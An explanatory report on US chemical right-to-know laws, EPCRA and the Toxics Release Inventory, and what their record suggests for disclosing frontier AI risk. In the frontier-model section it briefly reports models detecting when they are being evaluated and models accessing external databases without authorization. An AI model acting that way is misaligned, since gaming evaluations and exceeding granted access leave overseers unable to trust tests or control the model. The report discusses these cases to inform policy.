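# Right-to-know laws and hazard warnings as models for disclosing AI risk

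## What is a right-to-know law, and why compare it with AI risk?

A right-to-know law requires whoever creates a danger to inform the people exposed to it or the public. The best-known examples are American laws on chemicals. *Right-to-know legislation* (Price, 2024) traces them to the 1970s and 1980s, when pollution and hazardous waste had become national concerns. Congress passed the most famous of them, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, in 1986, after a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The act created a public database of toxic releases, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Federal workplace rules give similar rights to employees who handle chemicals, and California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list.

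A right-to-know law requires disclosure and may set no limit on pollution, whereas ordinary pollution law sets a limit and punishes whoever exceeds it. Under the TRI, for example, a factory must report what it releases, but other laws govern the amount. Case (2001), in *The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation*, calls this approach informational regulation. Firms must disclose their environmental performance to outsiders, in the hope that markets and public opinion will do some of a regulator's work. American securities law has relied on the same idea since the 1930s.

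Legislators have recently applied the right-to-know approach to artificial intelligence. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess severe risks from their models, and New York and Illinois have followed. No federal law does the same. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) explains that American developers have no general duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The chemical laws are a useful comparison because they have a record of about forty years, while the state AI laws are too new to have much of one. But language models differ from chemicals in ways that affect nearly every part of how disclosure works.

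### Who gets the information, and in what form

| Form | Main reader | Chemical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published data | Anyone who cares to look | The TRI, with yearly figures for each facility |
| Document passed along a supply chain | Workplaces that use the product | The safety data sheet, a standardized 16-section document that accompanies a hazardous chemical |
| Hazard warning | A consumer or passer-by, at the point of purchase or exposure | A Proposition 65 label or sign |
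| Report to a regulator | Officials | Routine reports on compliance with a permit |

One statute can use several of these. Price explains that under the 1986 act, facilities send inventories of their hazardous chemicals to emergency planners and the local fire department, and anyone may ask in writing for the more detailed version. Facilities report release figures to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them. Some suppliers must also tell their customers when a product contains a listed chemical.

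The line between public and official information is less sharp than the table suggests. Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, notes that most compliance reports are legally open to anyone who files a freedom-of-information request. In practice, few people except specialists can obtain, compile and understand them.

Readers also differ in what they can do with the information. The economist Tom Tietenberg, whose work Case reviews, observed that consumers can refuse to buy a product and workers can bargain over their jobs or leave them, but a factory's neighbours have no contract with it. They have to act indirectly, through the courts, the press or the legislature. Tietenberg thought disclosure was hardest to make work in this setting.

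What a disclosure covers also depends on its intended reader. The AI developer Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public includes 69,800 words on risk, about 30% of the total. *Chakravorti urges Anthropic to disclose AI public risks*, published by UA.News, reports Fortune commentator Bhaskar Chakravorti's objection that the filing treats catastrophic risks and lost jobs mainly as costs to Anthropic and its shareholders. He wants a separate statement for everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, so even an honest and very long filing can leave out most of what a member of the public would want to know.

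### Hazard and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between a hazard and a risk, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech, and many disputes about warnings depend on this distinction. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk* defines a hazard as something with the potential to harm you and a risk as the likelihood that it will. A full statement of a risk also covers how severe the harm would be.

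*Why a tiger is a hazard but not necessarily a risk*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), uses hydrogen cyanide as an example. The hazard is that cyanide is poisonous, whoever handles it and wherever it is. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels contain it in bound form, and chewing releases small quantities. Someone who follows the consumption instructions on the packet should come to no harm, while someone who eats the kernels by the handful faces a much larger risk from the same hazard. A label reading "contains cyanide" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help either person decide how many to eat.

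Assessing the risk from a hazard requires information about exposure. According to Beierle, a technical account of a chemical risk requires the source, the probability of a release, the number of people it would reach, the dose they would receive and the toxicity of the substance. The disclosure programmes he studied generally supplied one or two of these. The TRI has the same gap, since it reports the quantities released but not how dangerous they are to anyone. Cohen (2001) warns in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that figures without this context can draw attention to lesser hazards and to the wrong facilities.

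### Why make companies disclose at all?

One reason for disclosure is that people have a right to protect themselves and cannot do so in ignorance, so those who endanger them owe them the facts. Beierle found this view close to common ground in American politics, with even industry accepting that local communities should know about operations that put them at risk. He found less agreement on whether the press, campaign groups or people far away have any such right. William Sage, a legal scholar cited in Case's survey, makes a democratic version of the argument, that disclosure brings difficult decisions into the open so citizens can deliberate about them.

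The other reason is that disclosure changes what companies do. William Pedersen, also in Case's survey, argued that a disclosure programme is worth its cost only if the information has a realistic chance of prompting new regulation, or of prompting companies to act first to avoid it. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes the belief that information has such effects as largely unquestioned for two decades.

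The same law can succeed when judged by one of the two reasons and fail when judged by the other. Massachusetts and New Jersey required firms to track how toxic chemicals moved through their production processes. Beierle reports that the general public made very little use of the data. He also cites a survey in which 70% of 434 firms said that the planning had led them to find ways to use fewer toxic substances. The programmes therefore mostly failed to inform citizens but, if the firms' own account is right, did well at changing behaviour. The reverse can also happen, since neighbours who learn about a danger may prepare better for an accident even if the plant changes nothing.

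### How disclosure could change behaviour

Publishing a number does nothing to a smokestack. Somebody has to read it and act, and the literature offers several candidates.

The exposed people may avoid the danger by not buying a product or by buying a house somewhere else. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) mentions evidence that pollution levels influence homebuyers. Avoidance protects the people who manage it but doesn't necessarily reduce the pollution, since another family may buy the house.

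Investors and customers may react to a bad report. According to Cohen, it could lower a company's share price because investors may expect fines, cleanup bills and lost sales, or decide that the managers are worse than they had thought. Communities can also apply pressure through boycotts, pickets, lawsuits and opposition to permits. Cohen adds that this pressure works better where residents are richer and better educated, which is a problem for a right that is supposed to belong to everyone.

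Regulators also use disclosed data. According to Beierle, the EPA's air office used TRI data to check what industry had told it about emissions and to develop new standards. Such use doesn't require public outcry, or even public interest.

Last, the company may learn something about itself. Bradley Karkkainen, whose work Case summarises, argued that managers learned new facts about their own plants from the early TRI reports and could use them to compare themselves with competitors. Tomar (2023) found evidence that the comparison matters more than the discovery. He studied a federal programme that requires thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. Facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the data became public, apparently by benchmarking themselves against their peers and in anticipation of future legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing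 the data seems not to have reduced them.

Cohen warns that nobody can assume one programme's success will carry over to another without knowing which pathway produced it. If the TRI worked by surprising stock markets, it offers little guidance for companies without public shareholders. If it worked by letting managers compare themselves with hundreds of rivals, a similar programme would also need rivals to compare.

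### Frontier models, and what their developers know

The AI models in this report acquire their abilities by training on very large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses "foundation model" for a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then serve many applications. Frontier models are the most capable current foundation models. Since the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers tend to define these models by the computing power used to train them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, that set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

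The debate is mostly about three kinds of severe harm: people using a model to help make biological or chemical weapons, people using one to attack computer systems, and a model operating outside human control. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish these from harms for which the evidence is already clear, such as scams, fake intimate images and biased outputs. In mid-2025 they described the evidence on the three severe harms as unclear but growing. Some experts thought society-wide harm could come within months, and others thought it was decades away. The evidence has grown since then. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and have accessed external databases without authorization.

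The developer has most of the available information about these dangers, a gap economists call information asymmetry. A developer knows what went into training, what the model did in safety tests, how customers use it and what the company plans to train next. Kolt and colleagues also consider near misses worth reporting, along with cases where internal procedures failed or the company never adopted them. Outsiders can learn some things by questioning a released model, but they cannot examine one that the company uses only internally.

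A factory's operator also knows more than its neighbours, but for a well-studied chemical such as benzene, the extra knowledge is mostly about quantities, because the health effects are described in published research. With a new frontier model, only the developer may have investigated the hazard itself.

Even the developer has large gaps in its knowledge. Kolt and colleagues point out that new capabilities are often hard to predict. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests may understate the harm a model could do in use. A law that makes companies disclose what they know will therefore produce little information unless something also makes them investigate the risks.

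### Where chemicals and frontier models part company

There are very few frontier developers. The examples of frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues gave in March 2025 came from eight companies, and California requires only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess severe risks. Tomar could detect a change of a few percent because he had thousands of facilities to study. Nobody will be able to detect so small a change among eight companies, and a company that benchmarks itself against its peers will have only seven to compare with. But one newspaper or legislative committee could read everything the industry publishes.

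AI also has nothing like a measured dose. A pound of toluene is the same in Ohio as in Texas, and Karkkainen attributed much of the TRI's influence to figures that anyone could compare across plants and years. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues describe the available evaluations as nascent and ad hoc, with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Even the unit of exposure is hard to define. The number of users would be a poor measure, because one user who wants to make a pathogen matters more than a million who want help with homework. Disclosures about frontier models can describe hazards in some detail, but they leave the probability of harm largely to judgement.

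Most of the severe harms from AI have also not happened. Cohen observes that environmental disclosure reports what a company has already released, which is a weak guide to what it will do next. A record of a catastrophe would come too late to be useful. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but no fund could do so after an existential disaster.

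Bommasani and colleagues answer demands for observed harm by noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. The point is fair, but AI harm is harder to predict. Physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, but no one can yet calculate the chance that a given model contributes to a disaster. A closer parallel in chemical law is the risk management plan, in which the EPA requires facilities to describe the worst consequences of possible accidents. Though much less well known than the TRI, these plans may be a better precedent for AI.

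Finally, individuals cannot avoid the severe harms of AI through their own choices. A shopper can decline the apricot kernels, and the neighbour of a factory can move, at some cost. But someone can fall ill from an engineered pathogen without ever having used the model that helped to design it, and moving would not protect them. Everyone is in the position of Tietenberg's neighbour, with no contract to act through. A warning on a chatbot may help its user with the user's own risks, such as false answers, but it does nothing for third parties. For the severe harms, disclosure therefore has to work through investors, public pressure, regulators or the developers themselves. The argument from entitlement becomes simpler. Beierle recorded a doubt about whether people who are not at risk have any right to the information, but that doubt has little force when everyone is at risk.

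## What did the law passed after Bhopal require?

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) followed two accidents at Union Carbide plants. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from the company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)* puts the death toll at 3,800, while Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, puts it at more than 2,500, with over 200,000 injured.

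On August 11, 1985, the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, released a cloud of methylene chloride and aldicarb oxime, which it used to make another pesticide. The leak injured six workers and sent more than a hundred residents to hospital. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed fines of $32,100. It later agreed to accept $4,400 if the company bought an accident simulator to train its workers.

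Industrial workers and communities in several states wanted information about the hazardous materials around them before either accident, according to the EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*. After the accidents, environmental groups across the country pressed for figures on what factories released beyond their fences. The Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know* describes the federal act as a national version of protections that residents had first won locally.

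### The fight over routine emissions

The government first responded with a voluntary programme, which the EPA set up in June 1985 to help states and towns prepare for chemical accidents. Congress then made such preparation compulsory and used the programme's list of chemicals, unchanged, as the new law's list of "extremely hazardous substances".

Routine emissions were harder to legislate on than emergencies. An emergency law would obviously cover a chemical that kills in minutes, but a factory may also release small amounts of a carcinogen every day for decades without an accident. A House bill already required companies to inform the public about some 400 extremely toxic chemicals. An amendment by Bob Edgar, a Pennsylvania Democrat, extended reporting to routine emissions with long-term health risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. The League of Conservation Voters' *1985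 Scorecard Vote* (1985) gave dioxin, asbestos, vinyl chloride and benzene as examples.

The House adopted the amendment on December 10, 1985, by 212 votes to 211. Westword's *Informed Decisions* mistakenly gives this as the vote on the whole law. It also describes heavy lobbying against the legislation by the chemical industry and the Reagan administration.

Opponents complained mainly that the law would cost too much and that the numbers would mislead people. The Cry Wolf Project's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* quotes a trade association official who called the cost to small businesses of measuring their emissions "staggering". Before the first figures came out, the journalist Cristine Russell reported warnings from industry and government that raw totals had little meaning for public health and might frighten or numb the public. Congress addressed the first complaint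 by letting companies estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. It never really answered the second, which is close to Cohen's later criticism that release figures lack context.

EPCRA became law on October 17, 1986, as part of a larger act renewing Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. It created four duties: to help plan for chemical accidents, to report accidents immediately, to list the chemicals on site, and to report chemical releases every year.

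### Planning for accidents and reporting them

The U.S. Code's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017) requires each governor to appoint a state emergency response commission, which divides the state into districts and appoints a local emergency planning committee for each. There are now more than 3,000 districts. Each committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital staff, and representatives of the news media, community groups and companies that own facilities covered by the law.

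A facility that holds an extremely hazardous substance above a set amount, called the threshold planning quantity, has 60 days to notify the state commission and the local committee. It must also name an emergency coordinator and answer the committee's requests for information. The committee's plan identifies the facility, the routes its chemicals travel and places at extra risk, such as a nearby hospital. The plan also covers how to warn and evacuate people, and the committee reviews it every year.

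Congress left the thresholds to the EPA but set low defaults in case the agency was slow. If the EPA failed to publish one within 30 days, the threshold would be 2 pounds. Companies would also have to report accidental releases of as little as 1 pound until the EPA chose another quantity. Almost any industrial user would have crossed limits that low, so companies had good reason to want the agency to set its own.

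When more than the reportable quantity of a covered chemical escapes, the owner must immediately notify the state commission and the local committee's emergency coordinator by telephone, by radio or in person. The owner must identify the chemical, estimate the quantity released, and describe the health risks and any precautions, including evacuation. For some chemicals, Superfund law also requires a call to the National Response Center, a federal hotline. The owner must later file a written follow-up, which the public may read. None of these requirements apply if the release exposes only people on the site. A 2018 amendment also requires that local water systems be told promptly about releases that could contaminate their source water.

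### Inventories for firefighters and planners

In 2013 a fire at a fertilizer facility in West, Texas, set off the ammonium nitrate stored there, killing fifteen people, including some of the firefighters who responded. Fire crews need to know what a building contains before they go in, and EPCRA's inventory rules are meant to give them that information.

EPCRA builds on the safety data sheets that OSHA requires employers to have for each hazardous chemical. A facility must send these sheets, or a list of the chemicals, to the local committee, the state commission and the fire department. It must also send them an inventory by March 1 each year, covering the previous calendar year. The EPA may exempt small quantities.

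The inventory form has two versions. Tier I groups chemicals by type of hazard and gives amounts in broad ranges. Tier II names each chemical and adds how and where the facility stores it. The fire department can also inspect the site.

Members of the public can ask for Tier II information about a particular facility, and officials have 45 days to respond. If officials don't have the form, they must get it from the company for any chemical stored in amounts above 10,000 pounds. For smaller amounts, the person asking must explain why they need it, and officials may decline to pursue the request. A company can also have the exact storage location withheld from the public.

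This is a fairly weak form of publicity, because residents have to know that the committee exists and which factory to ask about. The committee must announce in local newspapers once a year that the files are available, but people who miss the notice may never learn of them.

### The annual release report

Section 313 of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory, in which the EPA publishes what facilities report without waiting for anyone to ask. A facility must report if it has at least 10 full-time employees, belongs to a covered industry and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical during the year. The current U.S. Code sets the usual threshold at 25,000 pounds for a chemical the facility manufactures or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways, such as a cleaning solvent. Congress phased in the 25,000-pound threshold, starting at 75,000 pounds for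 the first year's reports.

These thresholds are based on how much of a chemical a facility handles, regardless of how much escapes. A plant that uses 50,000 pounds and releases almost nothing must report, while one that uses 9,000 pounds and lets it all evaporate does not have to report its releases under the ordinary threshold. The employee minimum exempts very small workplaces, whatever they emit.

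The facility files a separate form for each chemical by July 1, covering the previous calendar year, with the EPA and with the state. The form asks for:

- how the facility uses the chemical, and the largest amount on site during the year, in ranges;
- how it treats or disposes of each waste stream, and how well the treatment works;
- the quantity that entered the air, water and land over the year.

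A senior official must certify that the report is accurate and complete. Since 1990, companies have also reported how much of each chemical they recycle, treat or burn for energy, and what they do to produce less waste. A company may withhold a chemical's identity if it can justify a trade-secret claim.

Companies may use monitoring data already collected under other laws, or "reasonable estimates" where they have none, so they don't have to measure anything new. A plant might calculate its air emissions from how much solvent it bought, how much remained in its products and how much it shipped away as waste. This kept costs down, but the figures can change when a company changes how it estimates them.

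Congress knew that reported releases could be wrong, so it ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study mass balance accounting, in which a plant tracks everything that comes in, gets used up, stays in storage or goes out. A large gap between what came in and what the plant could account for would suggest an error in the reported releases. The EPA considered collecting this data in the 1990s, but the federal form still doesn't require a full balance.

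The statute required the EPA to put the reports in a computer database that anyone could reach by "computer telecommunication", an unusual demand in 1986. More than 19,000 facilities filed over 74,000 reports for 1987, the first year. The EPA published a national summary in June 1989, almost a year after the reports came in. By 2010 it was releasing data in the same month as the reporting deadline. Outside groups built tools for searching the data, including RTKNet and Scorecard.

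The inventory has grown since then, though not steadily. The EPA added 286 chemicals and chemical categories in 1994, bringing the total above 600. In 1997 it extended reporting beyond manufacturing to mines, power plants, hazardous waste processors and several other industries. It later lowered the reporting thresholds for toxic substances that persist and build up in living things, including lead, for which the threshold became 100 pounds. In 2006 it let more facilities use a shorter, less detailed form, but Congress restored the fuller requirements in 2009. Senators Bob Dole and Bennett Johnston had earlier sponsored a bill that, according to Westword, would have drastically cut the list of chemicals.

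### Penalties and citizen suits

A company that failed to file an inventory or release report originally faced a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* (2026), from the online edition of federal regulations, lists a maximum of $71,545, and each day counts as a separate violation. For repeated failures to report accidental releases, the maximum is $214,637 a day, and someone who knowingly conceals a release can go to prison.

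Actual penalties can be much lower than these maximums imply. In 1994 Ashland Petroleum settled alleged failures to report releases for $1.56 million, then the EPA's largest EPCRA penalty. Only $312,000 was cash, and the rest was for environmental projects.

Anyone may also sue a facility for failing to file its data sheets, Tier I inventory, release reports or written follow-up after an accident. The person must first give 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the EPA is already pursuing the same violation. If the suit succeeds, the court can impose the civil penalties and order the company to pay the plaintiff's legal costs. People can sue the EPA too, for instance if it fails to maintain the database.

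The Public Interest Law Center used these provisions soon after the law passed, filing six complaints against Philadelphia companies that had under-reported their chemicals or filed nothing. All six settled after little litigation. A missing form is easy to prove, since the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the chemical harmed anyone, but proving that an estimate is too low would usually take evidence from inside the plant.

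### The 2026 changes

In February 2026 the EPA added sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate to the release inventory, bringing the number of listed PFAS to 206 (EPA, 2026). PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly and can accumulate in the body. Covered facilities must report the chemical if they handle more than 100 pounds of it in a year, and the first reports are due on July 1, 2027.

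The EPA ordinarily adds a chemical to the list by making a rule and defending its judgement of the evidence. In 2019, Congress made an exception for PFAS, under which certain regulatory decisions add a chemical automatically at the start of the following year. The EPA's *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2026) explains that this chemical was added because the agency had finalized a toxicity value for it. The listing took effect on January 1, before the EPA had updated its own regulations, and the agency didn't invite public comment because it had no discretion over the outcome.

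The other change of 2026 concerns the inventories that go to planners and fire departments. These rely on OSHA's definition of a hazardous chemical, but OSHA had revised its hazard categories in 2012 and 2024, and the EPA's form no longer matched them. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Conforms EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company with an up-to-date safety data sheet had to report 13 new or renamed categories as "hazards not otherwise classified". The form had no other place for them, and a firefighter would learn very little from that label.

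The EPA issued a final rule on June 22 adopting OSHA's categories. Sidley's *EPA + OSHA* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on August 21, though facilities have until January 1, 2028, to start using the new terms. The EPA expects them in the reports due in March 2028.

### One plant's reports

Suppose a paper mill with 80 full-time employees begins using chlorine on January 4, 2027. It uses 30,000 pounds over the year and never has more than 12,000 pounds on site. The EPA sets a planning threshold and a reportable quantity for each chemical, and this example assumes they are 100 pounds and 10 pounds for chlorine. The first delivery exceeds the planning threshold. On June 10 a valve fails, and 40 pounds of gas drift into a neighbouring street.

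| Deadline | What the mill owes | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 5, 2027 (60 days) | Notice that it holds an extremely hazardous substance | State commission and local committee |
| April 4, 2027 (three months) | Safety data sheet, or a list that includes chlorine | Local committee, state commission and fire department |
| June 10, 2027, immediately | Notice of the leak, with a written follow-up as soon as practicable | Local emergency coordinator and state commission |
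| March 1, 2028 | Inventory for 2027, using the new hazard categories | Local committee, state commission and fire department |
| July 1, 2028 | Release report for 2027 | EPA and the state |

The mill must file the release report because it used 30,000 pounds, which is above the 10,000-pound threshold for chemicals that a facility uses. If it had used 9,000 pounds, it would not have to file that report, but it would still have to give the fire department its inventory. The 40 pounds from the June leak count towards the year's air emissions, along with whatever the mill released in normal operation.

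None of the requirements in the table limits how much chlorine the mill may release. The mill would satisfy this part of EPCRA whether it released 5,000 or 20,000 pounds into the air, as long as it reported the amount accurately and on time. Any limit would have to come from another law or from the mill's permits. A similar mill that released only 50 pounds but never filed its report could face a penalty of up to $71,545 for each day the report was overdue.

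## Did the Toxics Release Inventory change what companies did?

Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, although the reporting rules did not require factories to release less. Officials gave the TRI much of the credit. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, cite a 1993 presidential memo claiming that sharing the data had given industry a strong incentive to pollute less. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes how this apparent success inspired disclosure policies throughout environmental law.

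Later research supports the weaker claim that disclosure probably contributed to the decline, but nobody has established how much. The best evidence is that disclosure worked indirectly, through state governments that used the data. The evidence that investors or neighbours forced companies to clean up is weaker than the TRI's reputation suggests.

### Why the 40% proves little

Facilities first reported to the TRI for 1987, but Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, notes that researchers widely regard that year's figures as unreliable, so most counts begin with 1988. The United States had no systematic record of toxic releases before the TRI, so nobody can tell whether they were already falling. If releases had been falling steadily by about 4.5% a year since 1980, that trend would account for the whole 40% decline by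 1999 without any effect from the law.

Researchers also had no obvious way to compare plants that disclosed with similar plants that didn't, because every large manufacturer that used the listed chemicals had to start reporting at the same time.

Other policies may also have reduced releases in those years. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and equipment that captures ordinary air pollutants can also capture toxic ones. The EPA also ran a voluntary programme called 33/50, in which companies promised to cut their releases of selected chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA measured progress from 1988 levels using TRI figures, so if the programme worked, one could credit either disclosure or the EPA's persuasion.

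A decline in figures that companies estimate for themselves could reflect cleaner plants, more favourable estimates or chemicals that no longer met the reporting threshold.

Researchers have therefore mostly asked the narrower question of whether investors, residents or plants behaved differently after a sudden event, such as the first publication of the data or an expansion of the list.

### Did investors punish polluters?

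The EPA first published the figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, after adjusting for market movements, so investors evidently learned something new from the figures. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell furthest after the inventory was published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. No other study comes as close to tracing every step from publication to lower emissions. But the finding is a correlation, and the firms that investors marked down may have differed from their rivals in other ways, such as how hard regulators were already pressing them.

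Bui also describes a study of the chemical industry by Khanna and colleagues. It found that share prices responded to repeated reports, which let investors compare one year with another. Companies that lost value then reduced their on-site releases. But companies sent more waste off site whether their share prices had risen or fallen, which may only move the pollution elsewhere.

All these results come from event studies, and Bui found a problem with how researchers had done them. An event study first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market. If the market returns *m* on a given day, the company should return about α + β*m*, where α and β come from its past prices. The abnormal return is whatever is left over:

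abnormal return = actual return − (α + β*m*)

Averaging over many companies should cancel out the random noise in each one. If the noise is independent across *N* companies, the variance of the average is σ²/*N*, where σ² is the variance for a single company. That works when each company has its event on a different day, as with a merger. But the EPA published everyone's TRI figures on the same day, so anything else that happened that day could move many of the shares together. With a correlation of ρ between companies, the variance becomes:

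(σ²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With 50 companies, even a small correlation (ρ = 0.1) makes the true standard error about 2.4 times the one that assumes independence. Bui's sample contained roughly 50 oil companies that reported to the TRI. On the first publication day they lost 0.7% on average, with an uncorrected standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying that error by 2.4 would make the loss statistically indistinguishable from zero.

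Bui dealt with the problem by treating all the reporting companies as one portfolio, so that each day supplied a single observation. Over 50 days around the announcements, the portfolio's abnormal return was statistically significant on four days, positive on two and negative on two. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. Companies whose releases had risen since the previous year did no worse than those whose releases had fallen.

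This doesn't refute Hamilton, because Bui studied only oil companies, and investors may care more about toxic releases from a chemical manufacturer. But Hamilton's test has the same flaw as Konar and Cohen's, so their results are less certain than they look.

### What happened inside the refineries

Most of Bui's study concerns the refineries themselves. They suit the study because crude oil makes up over 90% of their inputs, so they have little scope to lower their TRI figures by switching to unlisted chemicals, as many factories could. Bui linked each refinery's TRI reports to confidential Census data on what it bought and produced.

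Toxic air releases from refineries fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995. Releases to water rose by 54%, but from a much lower base. They rose by less than 3 million pounds, while air releases fell by some 42 million. Refinery output grew, so the fall in air releases didn't come from producing less. Between 1987 and 1992, the average plant's use of benzol, toluene, xylene and sulfuric acid also rose, while releases of those chemicals fell by between 1.7% and 22%.

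Bui concludes that the clean-up was real. Her measure of it comes from the refineries' own reports, so a plant that had only changed how it estimated its releases would look just as clean as one that had cut them. Census figures on revenue and costs provide some outside evidence. Cleaner refineries were slightly less productive, as one would expect if they were spending money on pollution control, but not if they had only changed how they estimated releases.

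Bui points to ordinary pollution law to explain why the refineries cleaned up. Counties that fail federal standards for common pollutants such as soot and sulfur dioxide face much stricter rules, including compulsory control equipment. Those rules aren't aimed at TRI chemicals, but refineries in these counties released 2.62 fewer pounds of toxics a year for each barrel of daily capacity. The average across the sample was 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on controlling common air pollutants also released fewer toxics into the air. A good part of the decline that people credited to disclosure may have been a by-product of these older regulations.

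Other laws can also raise toxic emissions as a side effect. Lee and Kaul (2025) studied California's cap-and-trade programme, which limits greenhouse gas emissions and lets companies trade allowances. Greenhouse gases fell, but toxic emissions from the covered facilities rose because the facilities treated less of their waste. A plant's TRI figures can therefore rise or fall because of a law on a different subject.

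### Which plants responded to a longer list

The longer chemical list, which took effect in 1995, gave researchers a second chance to study first-time disclosure by companies. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011), in *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, tracked 243 of the new chemicals at 38,086 facilities from 1995 to 2000.

The researchers compared trends between groups of plants to learn which kinds responded best. Over the six years, reported quantities rose by 0.42 on a logarithmic scale at plants in the same city as their headquarters, and by 0.68 at other plants. They rose by 0.40 at plants owned by private companies and by 0.75 at plants owned by publicly traded companies. These numbers don't convert neatly into percentages because the scale has to accommodate plants that reported zero. The differences also held when the researchers looked only at air emissions and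 weighted each chemical by its toxicity.

The quantities rose in every group, including the ones that did relatively well. Companies may have become better at finding and counting the new chemicals, so the increase doesn't show that disclosure backfired. Because every plant in the study had to disclose, the comparison can show which plants did better than others but not whether disclosure reduced releases on average.

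The ownership result is evidence against the theory that share prices drove the clean-up, because publicly traded companies should then have improved faster than private ones. Doshi and colleagues suggest that managers of public companies are under pressure to show quick profits, while private owners can afford improvements that take years to pay off. They offer two explanations for the headquarters result. Executives may be more embarrassed by pollution in the city where they live, or companies may find it easier to send experts to a nearby plant. In the published version, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2013) also found faster improvement at plants close to others owned by the same company, which fits either explanation.

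The researchers' conclusion about plant size changed between the 2011 draft and the final article. In the draft's main results, larger plants did better than smaller ones. Two of the researchers summarised the final article for The Regulatory Review and reported that larger plants did worse where there were few other establishments nearby, and about the same elsewhere. They read this as a sign that a dominant local employer can resist pressure from its neighbours. That is plausible, but I would put little weight on a result that depends so much on how the researchers set up the comparison.

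### Did residents take notice?

If home buyers care about toxic releases and learned something new from the TRI, house prices near dirty plants should have fallen when the figures came out and recovered as the plants cleaned up. Bui and Mayer tested both predictions on Massachusetts house prices from 1987 to 1992, using a price index for each ZIP code built from repeated sales of the same homes.

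Publishing the first TRI figures had essentially no effect on house prices, and neither did the later reductions in releases. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a price increase of more than 0.5%, even after an unusually large fall in releases.

Bui and Mayer found no sign that house prices failed to respond to the figures because residents already knew which plants were dirty. Prices didn't move ahead of the announcements, respond to releases that differed from a forecast, or move more in places where many people read newspapers. Ignorance of the TRI's existence is not an obvious explanation either, since major newspapers ran more than 430 reports on it between 1988 and 1995.

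They also found that releases fell more in richer ZIP codes, but the reductions had no relation to the political factors that might help a community put pressure on a plant. Economists' standard explanation for why such pressure fails is that organising takes time and money, and each neighbour benefits from a clean-up whether or not they helped to win it, so too few people help. Falling house prices may not deter a plant's owners either, and could even benefit them if they want to buy land to expand.

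The TRI's extension beyond manufacturing had a different result. The seven added industries, including power plants and mines, first reported for 1998, and their figures came out in 2000. The reported national total nearly tripled, to 7.3 billion pounds, although the pollution was not new. In *Toxic Assets*, Sanders (2012) compared more than 1,000 ZIP codes and found that median house prices fell by 2–3% where the new industries appeared in the data.

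In a later draft of *Toxic Assets*, Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) repeated the analysis with about 1.5 million individual home sales from the 26 weeks before and after the release. Home prices within half a mile of the largest 2% of polluters fell by around 8% relative to prices more than five miles away. Prices two to five miles away fell by about 3% on the same comparison.

Those relative figures are hard to interpret because prices in the comparison group, more than five miles away, rose by about 4% at the same moment, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Homes that fell 8% relative to that group therefore lost about 4% of their value. That agrees with the researchers' simpler before-and-after estimate of 4.5%, which is based on only about 3,300 homes. Beyond half a mile, the simpler comparison shows no fall. The timing is also uncertain, because the researchers place the release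 in March 2000 while the EPA announcement they quote is from May 11. The two-month difference matters because their method tests for a break in prices at a particular week.

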